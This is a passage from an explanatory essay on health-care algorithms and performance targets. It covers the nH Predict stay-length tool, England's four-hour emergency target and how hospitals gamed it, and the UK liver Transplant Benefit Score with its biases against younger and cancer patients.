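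Stays shortened most in for-profit facilities, where owners have the strongest reason to keep patients longer than necessary. One would expect this pattern if the algorithm was removing days that did patients little good. It also fits the research on empty beds and the finding that patients with broken hips did well after shorter stays. In the hip study, Medicare Advantage patients' readmission rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than traditional Medicare patients'. The researcher who studied nH Predict concluded that using an algorithm in this way can reduce relatively low-value care.

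Anyone who judges the system only by cases like Millam's has to explain this result. Reporters and lawyers hear from patients whom a denial harmed, but rarely from those who gladly went home a week earlier. The study includes both groups. However, it measures the combined effect of the algorithm and everything that came with it, including the case managers and the physicians' reviews, so it can't show whether adding a 1% target to the forecast did good or harm.

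Harm to a small group of patients can also be hard to see in an average. If 7 patients in 100 have their stays cut short and a tenth of those return to hospital as a result, the overall readmission rate rises by only 0.7 percentage points. If the rate would otherwise be about 25%, a simple comparison would need roughly 60,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

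Other research compares Medicare Advantage with traditional Medicare without isolating the effect of any algorithm. *Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Enrollees Who Switched to Traditional Medicare* covers 4,613 hospital stays and is useful because the patients, retired state employees in Ohio, had to change coverage when their mandatory private plan ended. After the switch, they received more intensive post-acute care, but deaths and readmissions within 30 days didn't change. The paper recommends longer follow-up of how well patients function.

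### What deaths and readmissions leave out

Most people go to a rehabilitation unit so that they can walk, dress and use the bathroom again. A patient who never recovers these abilities will still count as a success if they are alive and out of hospital a month later.

The evidence on patients' ability to perform everyday activities is mixed. *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* found that nursing facility patients in Medicare Advantage were 2.7 percentage points more likely to improve within 30 days than those in traditional Medicare. In 2015, 18.7% of the traditional Medicare patients had improved. Medicare Advantage patients also had slightly lower readmission and death rates. Tachibana (2025), in *Less Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Does Not Mean Worse Health*, concludes that traditional Medicare may be paying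 for unnecessary care.

But when researchers asked patients themselves, those in Medicare Advantage reported worse results than those in traditional Medicare, according to AIS Health's *MAOs Should Get Member Feedback, Rethink PA as Post-Acute Outcomes Decline* (2023). McKnight's, a trade publication for nursing homes, says they reported less improvement in function. Facility staff and patients may judge improvement differently. The two types of insurance also attract different people, which makes either comparison hard to interpret.

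Families' work is even less visible. In the 2025 study, Medicare Advantage patients spent 1.9 more days in the community during the 100 days after leaving hospital. Most people would rather be at home, but this measure counts a day the same whether the patient is independent or a daughter has given up work to lift her out of bed. Michelle Freed told Ross and Herman that her mother came home while still using a feeding tube for 15 hours a day, and that the family had to hire a caregiver.

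Harm can also go unseen when families pay the nursing home themselves after an insurer stops paying. Lokken's family spent about $150,000 on his care after UnitedHealth stopped covering his therapy, according to Ars Technica. If such spending keeps a patient safe, the records show a shorter covered stay with no readmission, just as they would if the extra days had been unnecessary. To distinguish these cases, a study of nH Predict would have to count what families spent and the care they gave.

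Where patients go may matter more than how long they stay. Home Health Line describes an April 2026 study of more than 270,000 people with strokes or broken hips. Stroke patients in Medicare Advantage more often went home with visiting care, and among stroke patients who did, deaths rose by a relative 7.1% at 30 days and 18% at 90 days. These results suggest that 30 days may be too short a follow-up, but they don't contradict the nH Predict study, which found no significant change in who entered a nursing facility.

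Some of the saving may also reappear as a cost to hospitals. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes and other providers, reports research in which Medicare Advantage patients stayed in hospital 2 to 9 days longer than traditional Medicare patients before moving to post-acute care. The research didn't test whether insurers' reviews caused the delay. If they caused even part of it, insurers saved on nursing home beds by keeping patients in hospital beds that other patients needed.

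## When have waiting-time targets helped patients?

A length-of-stay target can cut off care a patient still needs, but emergency department patients spend much of their time waiting, so a target that shortens their visits is more likely to help them. England's four-hour target is the best-studied example. Hospitals gamed it in several ways, but it still appears to have saved thousands of lives.

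### The four-hour limit

From December 2004, at least 98% of patients had to leave the emergency department within four hours of arriving, whether they went home, to a ward or to another hospital. The four hours include examination and treatment as well as time in the waiting room. The government lowered the threshold to 95% in November 2010.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) describes strong pressure on hospitals to meet the target. Managers who kept missing it were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011/12, a hospital that fell below 95% in any week was fined about $300 for every patient who stayed too long, while it earned only $140 from an average emergency patient. Hospitals installed software that tracked how long each patient had been there and alerted doctors as the limit approached.

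In England, the government published hospital ratings based partly on waiting times. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror." The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, although more people were coming. Waits for planned admissions fell too. In March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than a year, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, where governments didn't put the same pressure on managers.

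### What the spike shows

These figures show that hospitals met the target, but they don't measure whether patients became healthier. England introduced the limit everywhere at once and had no systematic records of earlier emergency waits, so researchers had no comparison group and no baseline.

Gruber and colleagues instead used the pattern of departure times in records of 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving spikes sharply just before four hours. Records from a major American hospital show no such spike.

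The researchers estimated what would have happened without the target by fitting a smooth curve to departures outside the range of 180 to 400 minutes and using it to fill the gap. They chose 400 minutes as the upper limit because the surplus of patients before four hours then matched the shortage after it.

To measure the target's effect on deaths, researchers must also account for a change in which patients leave just before the limit. This group now includes many patients who would otherwise have left later, and they tend to be sicker. The group's death rate would therefore rise even if the target changed nobody's health.

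Suppose that without a target 1,000 patients would leave between three and four hours, and 2% of them would die within 30 days. Another 600 would leave after four hours, and 4% of them would die. The target gets 400 of those 600 out before the limit. If it has no effect on anyone's health, the 1,400 people who now leave between three and four hours will include $20+16=36$ deaths. If the records show only 31, the target has prevented five deaths, or 14%. In general, the effect is

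$$\Delta=m-\left[\rho\,m_{\text{early}}+(1-\rho)\,m_{\text{late}}\right]$$

Here $m$ is the death rate in the records, $m_{\text{early}}$ and $m_{\text{late}}$ are the two rates without a target, and $\rho$ is the share of the group who would have left before four hours anyway.

### Fewer deaths and more admissions

The study's published 2023 version reports that the target cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes and cut mortality by 14%. The 2019 draft gives the details.

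| Outcome | Effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Time in department, all patients | 7 minutes shorter |
| Time in department, patients in the 180–400 minute window | 21 minutes shorter |
| Time in department, patients moved ahead of the limit | 59 minutes shorter |
| Chance of admission to a ward | 4.6 percentage points higher (12%) |
| Tests in the department | 4.6% more |
| Cost of hospital stays | 5% higher |
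| Deaths within 30 days | 0.4 percentage points lower (14%) |
| Deaths within a year | 3.1% lower |

Hospitals probably made many of the extra admissions to stop the waiting-time clock. Patients didn't spend significantly more days in hospital or have more procedures, so Gruber and colleagues call these admissions "placeholders." Hospitals still received payment for them, which accounts for most of the extra cost.

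The researchers estimate that in 2012/13 the target kept 17,800 people alive for at least 30 days, or about 97 per department. If the benefit lasted only one year, the policy cost $43,000 per year of life saved, slightly above the range that British health authorities usually accept.

The estimate compares hospitals under the target with how the same hospitals would have done with the same staff and software but no incentive tied to the four-hour mark. It therefore leaves out any benefit from hospitals hiring more people or reorganizing their departments because of the target.

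### Did shorter waits save the lives?

The target changed both waiting times and admissions, so either could have saved lives. Gruber and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing groups of patients. Across 36 diagnosis groups, waiting times and mortality fell more for patients with more dangerous conditions, but admissions did not rise more. When wards were crowded, the target produced fewer extra admissions but reduced waits and deaths about as much as usual. Both comparisons suggest that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved lives.

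The causes of death also support this conclusion. Circulatory, respiratory and digestive conditions, many of which need fast treatment, accounted for about 70% of the fall in deaths. About half of the time saved came from shorter waits before treatment began, and most of the rest came from shorter treatment in the department, so admitted patients could see a specialist sooner.

A VoxEU column on the study acknowledges that this part of the evidence isn't causal, because the groups may differ in other ways. The 2019 draft also converts minutes into deaths incorrectly, multiplying 0.001 percentage points per minute by 19 minutes and getting 2.2 points instead of about 0.02. The group comparisons are therefore better evidence that shorter waits helped than of how much each minute mattered.

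### Could the 14% be wrong?

The method assumes that the target didn't affect patients who left within three hours. If doctors had neglected these patients to treat slower ones, the study would have missed the harm. To check, Gruber and colleagues looked at whether new arrivals waited longer when many other patients were close to the four-hour limit. Only arrivals with longer predicted visits did, because doctors turned to the patients who were about to pass the limit. The study's averages include these delayed arrivals.

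The method also assumes that the patients staff hurried were typical of everyone who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. A target can't change anyone's age, so an apparent effect on age would mean staff were choosing whom to hurry. The researchers found no such effect for age or arrival by ambulance, but hurried patients were slightly more likely to be women and scored 4% higher on a measure of earlier illness. Hurrying sicker patients would make the target look less effective than it was.

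However, the records don't show how sick each person was that day. If staff left behind patients who were too unstable to move, those who stayed past four hours would be unusually sick, and the method would overestimate how many of the others would have died. In the invented example, the benefit disappears if 2.75% of the 400 hurried patients would have died, instead of 4%.

Two facts make this less likely. A typical department had only three or four patients approaching the limit in any hour and about as many doctors on shift, so staff seldom had to choose between them. Deaths from cancer also didn't fall significantly. An hour's delay in an emergency department should hardly affect those deaths, but they would probably have fallen if the patients who were rushed had been healthier.

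False records could also explain the spike. If staff record times honestly, the last digits should be spread evenly from 0 to 9. Using that test, the researchers estimated that fewer than 1% of the times were wrong. Hospitals also couldn't alter the number of deaths, which came from national death records.

### How hospitals gamed their targets

Earlier records look less reliable. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Patients may misremember, but the gap is large, and Bevan and Hood point out that nobody systematically audited the figures.

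They also describe ways hospitals met the target without falsifying records. Hospitals canceled operations and brought in extra staff while the government was measuring performance. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for an emergency admission, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

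Some of these tactics did more harm than others. Extra staff help patients for as long as they stay, but waiting ambulances are dangerous because their crews can't answer other calls. The economists Yuan and Clarke found that after new funding, delays in handing over ambulance patients fell by half, crews reached the most critical patients 2.5 minutes sooner, and 30-day survival rose by 3.6%. If someone died at home because the nearest crew was stuck outside a hospital, a study of emergency department records would miss that death.

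Ambulance services had their own target of reaching 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, note that only England made this target part of a ranking system. Some English services had managed only 40% before then, and afterwards even the slowest reported nearly 70%. But an official investigation found signs that a third of services had "corrected" their response times to under eight minutes.

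The worst documented harm from a waiting-time target was to eye patients. One hospital shortened the wait for new patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result. A target for new patients leaves out people already being treated for glaucoma, who need regular care to slow their loss of vision.

Hospitals can still end a patient's measured wait without finishing their care. In the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *The State of Emergency Medicine in England*, clinicians report pressure to move patients to same-day emergency units because the hospital won't measure their long waits there.

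### After the limit has passed

Once a patient has stayed more than four hours, the hospital has missed the target for that patient and gains nothing on this measure by hurrying. The patient could then lose priority to someone who still has twenty minutes left.

Recent figures fit this concern but don't prove it. The share of patients who left major departments within four hours rose from 59% in 2024 to 60.5% in 2025, but the number who spent at least 24 hours in an emergency department reached 489,138, about 150,000 more than three years earlier. Full wards could also explain the increase in long stays, since hospitals filled an average of 93.1% of their beds.

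The ratio behind RCEM's estimate of excess deaths comes from the records of 5.2 million people admitted to English hospitals between 2016 and 2018. Deaths began to exceed the expected number after five hours in the department and kept rising up to 12 hours, beyond which the records were unreliable. The analysis adjusted for age, other illnesses and crowding, but lacked measurements such as blood pressure that would show how sick people were on arrival, so it can't prove that waiting caused the deaths. It supports Gruber and colleagues' result, because the two studies reach similar conclusions by methods with different weaknesses.

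Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026) studied medical patients who waited in the emergency department after a doctor had decided to admit them. They estimate one extra death for every 69 patients who waited more than four hours for a bed. Each hour of waiting was also associated with a hospital stay 2.15 hours longer. If a hospital admitted 12,000 such patients a year and they waited the study's average of 6.2 hours, the extra time in hospital would fill about 18 beds all year.

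Howlett and colleagues conclude that these delays cause much of the bed shortage, and that a hospital could clear its backlog by admitting one extra patient a day for three weeks. That may be too optimistic, because crowding could lengthen both the wait for a bed and the stay on the ward. If so, ending the wait wouldn't free all 18 beds.

*Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients* followed 6,170 older patients. Those who took more than four hours to reach the ward had 44% higher 30-day mortality, after adjustment for age, other illnesses and time to surgery. The delayed patients were also more likely to have arrived outside normal hours, when care may differ in other ways.

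Evidence from Australia is less favorable. *Intensive care unit admission from the emergency department* studied patients there under a national four-hour target. Those who reached intensive care within four hours died more often than those who took longer, but the difference disappeared after adjustment. Staff probably moved the sickest patients first. The result doesn't show whether the target helped or harmed these patients, because they would have had priority without it.

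### Why the English target worked

The English target limited waits that were themselves harmful. An hour's wait can be fatal for a patient with a stroke or a serious infection. In LungIMPACT, however, faster X-ray reports made no detectable difference to when lung cancer patients were diagnosed.

Doctors also kept control over treatment. The target limited how long a patient could stay in the department, not which tests doctors ran or whether they sent the patient home. A doctor who was still unsure at three hours and fifty minutes could admit the patient. That distorted the decision and cost money, but it was usually safer than sending home someone who might be seriously ill. At the eye hospital, by contrast, the easy way to meet the target was to cancel appointments that patients needed.

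The level of performance probably mattered too. Between 2011 and 2013, close to 95% of patients left within the limit, including most people with minor problems. The remaining long stays were mostly those of sicker patients, so a hospital could improve its figure only by speeding up their care. At 60%, many minor cases also miss the limit, and they are the easiest to speed up. This may be why the target seems to have helped the sickest patients in 2011–2013, while RCEM's president complains that it now draws attention to the least sick.

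Independent death records made it possible to find out that the target had worked. Someone who saw only the spike at four hours and the placeholder admissions could reasonably have concluded that hospitals were gaming the target without helping patients.

No study has tested these conditions separately. They explain the results of one target in one country. A different limit, or the same limit in more crowded hospitals, might not have the same effect.

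### The official measures in 2026

England has kept the 95% standard but also has an interim target of 78%. The interim target includes minor-injury units, where most visits are short, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60.5% figure for major departments. RCEM wants the government to use bed occupancy as a system-wide measure as well, so that emergency departments aren't held solely responsible for long waits.

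In the United States, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services adopted a new measure called Emergency Care Access & Timeliness in late 2025. Hospitals can report it voluntarily for 2027 and must do so from 2028. It counts the share of visits in which at least one of these things happens:

- the patient waits more than an hour for a treatment space with adequate privacy;
- the patient leaves before a clinician has evaluated them;
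- the patient waits more than four hours for a bed after the decision to admit;
- the patient spends more than eight hours in the department.

The privacy rule makes it harder to count a trolley in a hallway as a treatment space. Measuring the wait for a bed separately also shows delays that start on the wards. But each visit counts only once, so if a patient has already waited 70 minutes for a treatment space, finding them a bed quickly won't improve the hospital's score.

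### Would the same target work for software?

These targets all applied to people, who had other reasons to look after their patients. Gruber and colleagues expect hospitals' concern about deaths to limit how far they favor one patient over another to meet the target. A scheduling program takes deaths into account only if somebody builds them into its objective or constraints.

Suppose a program assigns the next free doctor to maximize the share of patients who leave within four hours of arriving. Irene arrived four hours and ten minutes ago, so treating her can't improve the figure. A man with a sprained wrist arrived three and a half hours ago and needs twenty minutes of treatment. The program sends the doctor to him, then to the next patient who can still leave on time, and passes over Irene until no such patients remain. A nurse working to the same target would notice that Irene was struggling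 to breathe and fetch a doctor.

Waiting does the same harm whether a nurse or a program sets the order, so a time limit could still be useful in software. The 14% fall in deaths is a poor guide to what the software would achieve, because it depended on doctors ordering extra tests to reach decisions sooner and admitting patients when they were unsure. A program that can only reorder the queue can do neither, so it can meet the target only by changing who waits.

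## Can a better objective be written?

If a program passes over Irene because she has missed the four-hour limit, its designers should rewrite its objective. They could train the model on a label closer to need, rule out certain results, add the missing aims as weighted terms, or rank patients by how much a service would help them. Each can improve care but requires information and value judgments that hospital records don't contain. The United Kingdom's score for allocating donated livers is a demanding test of whether a better objective can be written, because its designers set out to measure benefit and compared several objectives before choosing one.

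### A label closer to need

Adding health to the label removed most of the racial gap in Optum's score, but a health label built from medical records still misses undiagnosed illness. Suppose doctors have diagnosed 90% of the chronic conditions in group A and 60% of those in group B, whose members see a doctor less often. If a program admits everyone with at least 4.5 predicted diagnoses, patients in group A need $4.5/0.9=5$ actual conditions to get in, while patients in group B need $4.5/0.6=7.5$.

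Group B has to be 50% sicker, compared with 43% in the earlier example with a cost label, so the health label would be slightly worse here. A health label is fairer only if the gap in diagnosis is smaller than the gap in spending, and a hospital can't calculate either gap from its billing records. It could examine a random sample of the people it serves, including those who never visit, and compare the results with their charts. Some people would refuse, but even a few hundred examinations could reveal a gap this large.

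### Constraints and weights

A constraint is a condition that an optimizer must meet, even if doing so lowers its score. A weighted term adds another aim to the score at a fixed exchange rate. To see the difference, suppose the manager of the clinic with 480 minutes, 28 simple patients and 9 complex ones doesn't know whether a complex visit does two or six times as much good as a simple one.

| Booking rule | Patients | Benefit if complex visits do 2 times as much good | Benefit if 6 times |
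|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the number of patients | 33 | 38 | 58 |
| Same, but with at least 7 complex patients | 27 | 34 | 62 |
| Count each complex visit as 5 | 21 | 30 | 66 |

The constraint always gives the second-best result of the three, so a manager who is unsure what complex visits are worth can use it to limit the damage from a wrong guess.

The program will still book exactly seven complex patients, because an eighth would lower its score. Someone also has to think of the right constraint, as researchers did with the maximum wait for X-rays.

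Constraints can also make small differences matter too much. American rules sort liver patients into classes, and patients on either side of a boundary can get very different priority even if they are almost equally sick. OPTN (2024), the network that runs US organ allocation, describes a 2018 plan to replace these classes with a points system.

Points remove the boundaries, but someone must choose how many points each factor gets. MELD 3.0, the American score for how urgently a patient needs a liver, gives women 1.33 extra points. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of US allocation scores, objects that the addition lacks a biological justification and contradicts the aim of a purely objective score. But leaving the points out would also be a choice, because the score uses creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function that tends to be lower in women than in equally ill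 men.

Statistics can show how many people with a given test result die within three months, but not how many months of unbearable itching should count as much as a one-point rise in the risk of death. If the designers leave itching out, they have set its weight at zero. The weights in the race-aware scheduler depend on a similar judgment about how much idle time a clinic will accept to shorten the wait of the group that waits longest. Somebody with the authority to make these judgments should publish them and answer for them, because otherwise whoever writes the code makes them by default.

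### Who should get 100 places?

Suppose a program of nurse visits has 100 places and 200 candidates. Half the candidates have a 40% risk of an emergency admission, which the visits would lower by 2 percentage points. The other half have a 15% risk, which the visits would lower by 8 points.

| Who gets the places | Admissions avoided | Admissions among all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 55 |
| The 100 people at 40% risk | 2 | 53 |
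| The 100 people at 15% risk | 8 | 47 |

Ranking by risk gives the places to the people in greater danger but avoids only a quarter as many admissions. A manager could argue that the worst-off should be helped first, but would then have to value one avoided admission in the high-risk group more than four in the other group.

Ranking by benefit can be unfair in a different way, because the benefit depends on the program as well as the patient. In Camden, patients with stable housing were more likely to take part. If nurse visits do little for high-risk patients because nurses can't find them, a benefit ranking will favor people with a fixed address. Finding a better way to reach patients without one might do more good than changing the ranking.

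Benefit is also harder to predict than risk. A hospital can estimate risk from ordinary records, but to estimate benefit it has to compare people who got help with similar people who didn't. Suppose it runs a trial with 800 patients, the size of the Camden trial, divided equally between two risk groups and between treatment and control. If the treatment effect is truly 6 points larger in one group than in the other, the trial still has about a 15% chance of ranking the groups in the wrong order. A model that has to distinguish many kinds of patient will make far more mistakes with the same data.

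*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) used real-world data to test ranking people by risk and ranking them by estimated benefit. Ranking by risk usually did better than choosing people at random. The data sets often held too little information to predict who would gain most, which made ranking by estimated benefit difficult in practice.

When the researchers then simulated a more accurate estimate of benefit, ranking by benefit consistently did better than ranking by risk, even with some bias in the estimate and a preference for helping people at high risk. Only an extremely strong preference reversed the result. The simulation shows the potential value of better data, but not that a hospital can get such an estimate today. The researchers suggest that administrative records might help. These records can mislead about cause and effect,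 but they may support much stronger predictions than a small trial.

Better prediction may not be the best use of the money, however. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares it with simply serving more people, using a ratio that Perdomo introduced in 2024:

$$\text{PAR}=\frac{\text{marginal value of expanding access}}{\text{marginal value of better prediction}}$$

Suppose a hospital could spend the same sum on a few more places, which would reach six more of its sickest patients, or on a better model, which would reach four more. The ratio of the two gains is 1.5, so the hospital should add the places. If the places instead cost twice as much as the better model, it should improve the model. The paper's ratio is for finding the worst-off patients, so a hospital that wanted to maximize benefit would have to count avoided admissions instead.

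### How the UK's liver score works

There aren't enough donor livers for everyone who needs one. BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that about 700 people were on the UK waiting list and that 69 had died in the previous year before they could get a transplant. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, explains that until 2018, transplant centers received livers from their own geographic zones and chose patients by estimated need.

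The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the health service considered for a national scheme for allocating livers. Ranking by need gives the liver to the person most likely to die without it, ranking by utility to the person who would live longest after the transplant, and ranking by benefit to the person whose life it would extend the most. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* notes that most countries have ranked by urgency, partly because survival after treatment is hard to predict.

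The UK chose benefit. In a simulation that *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life across the population. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the authority that allocates organs, has used a Transplant Benefit Score for most adults on the list. If $S_1(t)$ is the predicted chance that a patient is alive at time $t$ with the liver on offer and $S_0(t)$ is the chance without a transplant, the score is

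$$\text{TBS}=\int_0^{5\text{ years}}S_1(t)\,dt-\int_0^{5\text{ years}}S_0(t)\,dt$$

Each integral is the number of days the patient can expect to live during the next five years. A patient expected to live 1,600 of those days with the liver and 400 without it scores 1,200.

According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a patient's score is based on 16 facts about the patient, such as age and blood test results, and 6 about the donor, so it changes with each liver. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if the surgeon declines, the offer goes to the next patient.

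The scheme also has constraints. Before ranking anyone, the software excludes patients whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg. It sends a random 10% of livers to a separate list for "variant syndromes." Patients on this list, whom the software ranks by waiting time, have problems the score doesn't capture well, such as itching so severe that they can't sleep.

This reserve guarantees offers but not transplants. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the variant list was offered 491 of 4,910 livers, exactly the intended 10%. But named patients on that list received only 209 transplants, about 8% of all transplants to named patients, while those on the main list received 2,389. A narrower weight limit of 10 kg for variant patients may be one reason.

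### Why younger patients lost out

The developers limited the score to five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. A patient group objected in 2015, well before the scheme began, that the limit would understate how much younger patients could gain. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues attribute the scheme's bias against younger patients to the five-year limit.

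Researchers later applied the score to 1,808 patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit. Older and younger patients had equally severe liver disease by the usual blood-test score, but very different benefit scores.

| Median | Age 25–49 | Age 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

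Five years is 1,826 days, so both groups come close to the maximum with a transplant. Almost all of the difference comes from how long patients would live without one. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that a score meant to balance need with survival after surgery mostly measures need.

In the Edinburgh results, many younger patients could reach a score likely to bring a liver offer, but only with extremely severe disease, while some older patients could reach it before they were sick enough to qualify for the list. The results suggest that Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, exaggerated slightly when telling the Financial Times that patients under 45 couldn't score high enough for priority however ill they were.

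Waiting times changed in the same direction. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* reports that people aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than people over 60. The gap grew to 156 days under the new scheme.

### Would a longer horizon be better?

Suppose Maya is 30 and Tom is 65, and both could use the same liver.

| Years | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
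| Life without a transplant | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Life with a transplant | 35 | 14 |
| Lifetime gain | 32.5 | 13.3 |
| Gain within five years | 2.5 | 4.3 |

The five-year score ranks Tom above Maya, although Maya would gain more than twice as many years over a lifetime. PSC Support's *Share your view on how livers are offered* gives a similar example, in which the scheme rates two patients the same although one gains 30 years and the other gains 6. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood.

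But choosing Maya isn't clearly right either. Both versions of the score compare a transplant now with no transplant ever, but Maya might get a later liver. If a second liver arrives in a year, giving the first to Tom lets both live, for a total of about 49 years. If Maya gets the first instead, Tom dies before the second arrives, and the total is about 36 years. If no second liver reaches Maya in time, choosing Tom gives a total of 16.5 years.

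On these numbers, Tom should go first if Maya has more than about a 60% chance of getting another liver in time. In the yearly groups NHS Blood and Transplant followed, 59% to 74% of adults who joined the list for a planned transplant received one within a year. A lifetime horizon could therefore lead to more deaths when patients like Maya can safely wait, although waiting does harm that neither score includes. One patient who joined the list in their twenties told PSC Support that they had secretly planned to end their life if things got any worse.

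Narayanan and colleagues suggest using better data, limiting how far the ages of recipients can depart from what society considers fair, or removing age from the score. They like the last option least. If older patients die sooner at the same level of disease, a model that can't use age will underestimate their risk, and more of them may die waiting.

### How the score treated cancer

For most of the scheme's first three years, patients on the list whose cancer began in the liver rarely scored high enough to receive a transplant. The algorithm predicted that they would survive longer without one than otherwise identical patients without cancer, so a transplant appeared to benefit them less.

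The developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, from different data sources. Each model could look reasonable on its own, because the error appeared only when someone gave both the same invented patient and added cancer to one version. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) argued for algorithms that patients and doctors can readily understand.

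Lower priority for cancer patients may have some medical basis. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues noted in a reply in The Lancet that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and can do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify a lower score for some cancer patients, but it doesn't explain why adding cancer to a patient's record should lengthen the predicted survival without a transplant.

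NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022, partly to correct the problem. In their joint response, *NLOS Review* (2025), PSC Support and six other patient groups were still asking whether the change had worked.

In May 2023 the authority also set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer. The factor was statistically significant, so removing its effect was a judgment by the people overseeing the score. The October 2025 policy still lists inpatient status among the 16 patient characteristics, and a patient reading the list would not know that it might have no effect.

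### The authority's reply and the review

NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system saves lives. Early results support the second claim. In the system's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell, survival after joining the list improved, and survival after surgery didn't get worse.

The later figures are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Among each later year's new patients, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic temporarily closed several centers, so the worse years may not reflect the score. The scheme introduced national sharing and the benefit score together, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing explains part of the improvement. Neither comparison shows whether another national score would have saved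 more lives.

In 2025 a committee reviewed the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the committee's draft report that September, describes recommendations for a simpler score based on need. The score would include quality of life and would not use unadjusted age. Patients with certain diagnoses would get standard extra points, and patients could appeal their priority. The committee acknowledged in its draft that doctors lack validated tools for measuring quality of life in this setting.

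These changes would move the UK away from the benefit objective it adopted in 2018. That is reasonable if doctors can predict deaths on the waiting list more reliably than survival after a transplant, as the British Liver Trust says. The five-year limit had already made the score depend mostly on need, so the UK would give up less than it might seem.

Adding quality of life to a transplant score could lower the priority of disabled people, if the score values a year of life after the transplant less when the patient has a disability. Giving extra points for suffering that a transplant would relieve avoids this, but someone still has to decide how many points.

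The Liver Advisory Group makes recommendations of this kind for livers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* give one vote to each transplant center and one to a representative for children, so doctors hold nearly all the votes. Manas (2025) reports in *Medical Director Bulletin* that NHS Blood and Transplant has since recruited patient partners for all its organ groups and made their attendance a requirement for a valid meeting.

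Manas also announced that the committee had finished its review and that Ian Rowe, one of the critics who wrote the 2023 letter, would co-lead the work of carrying it out. That work may be slow. PSC Support complained that for more than five years the authority had failed to make some changes it had already agreed to.

### Optimizing less

An organization that can't write a good enough objective can rely less on the one it has. The liver score is calculated to five decimal places, so a difference of a few hours in predicted life can determine who gets an offer. The predictions are much less precise than that. Suppose the authority treated everyone within 50 days of the top score as tied and let doctors choose among them. Each liver would then provide at most 50 fewer days of predicted life, or about 4% of the median older patient's benefit. When choosing, doctors could consider pain, exhaustion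 or a long wait.

Goldilocks' Law offers some support for this approach by showing that even a poor objective can do some good if the optimizer stays close to a harmless starting policy. But a rule that keeps a new scheme close to current practice will also preserve whatever is wrong with that practice.

The UK already allocates many livers without using the national score. When a donor is declared dead after the heart stops, the liver goes to a nearby transplant center, whose doctors choose the recipient. These livers accounted for 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first 90 months. They carry roughly twice the risk of failure, but PSC Support calls them a lifeline for some of its patients, because doctors could use them to help people still waiting under the national score. PSC Support wants centers to keep this freedom until a new scheme has proved fair.

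This is evidence that discretion helped some patients, but not that it made the system fairer overall. When a doctor gives a liver to a long-suffering patient in the next room, another patient doesn't get it, perhaps one with a less persuasive consultant. The scheme's records don't show whether the doctors' choices produced better results than the score would have.

Clinicians' judgment has a mixed record elsewhere too. Doctors did little to correct Optum's cost score, and triage nurses in Northern California missed about a third of critically ill patients. Narayanan and colleagues, who are generally skeptical of predictive algorithms, accept that people are also biased and say that whether human or algorithmic biases are worse depends on the setting.

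Staff may also ignore a useful score. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended employment programs for jobseekers, based on estimates of how much each would help. The caseworkers mostly disregarded it. If hospital staff did the same, a better estimate of benefit would change little.

Discretion is most valuable when a clinician knows something the score leaves out, such as that a patient can no longer sleep. It is harder to justify when the clinician only weighs the same blood tests differently. A hospital could therefore let staff depart from the ranking if they record a reason based on something the score leaves out. This would slow some decisions, and a determined doctor could usually find a reason, but others could check it.

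Patients also need a way to question the ranking, which requires knowing how it works. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, discovered by accident that the liver score would decide her place in line. The health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. She eventually used a web app built by a surgeon and his team to work out how the score treated younger patients.

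## How can a wrong objective be found, and who is obliged to look?

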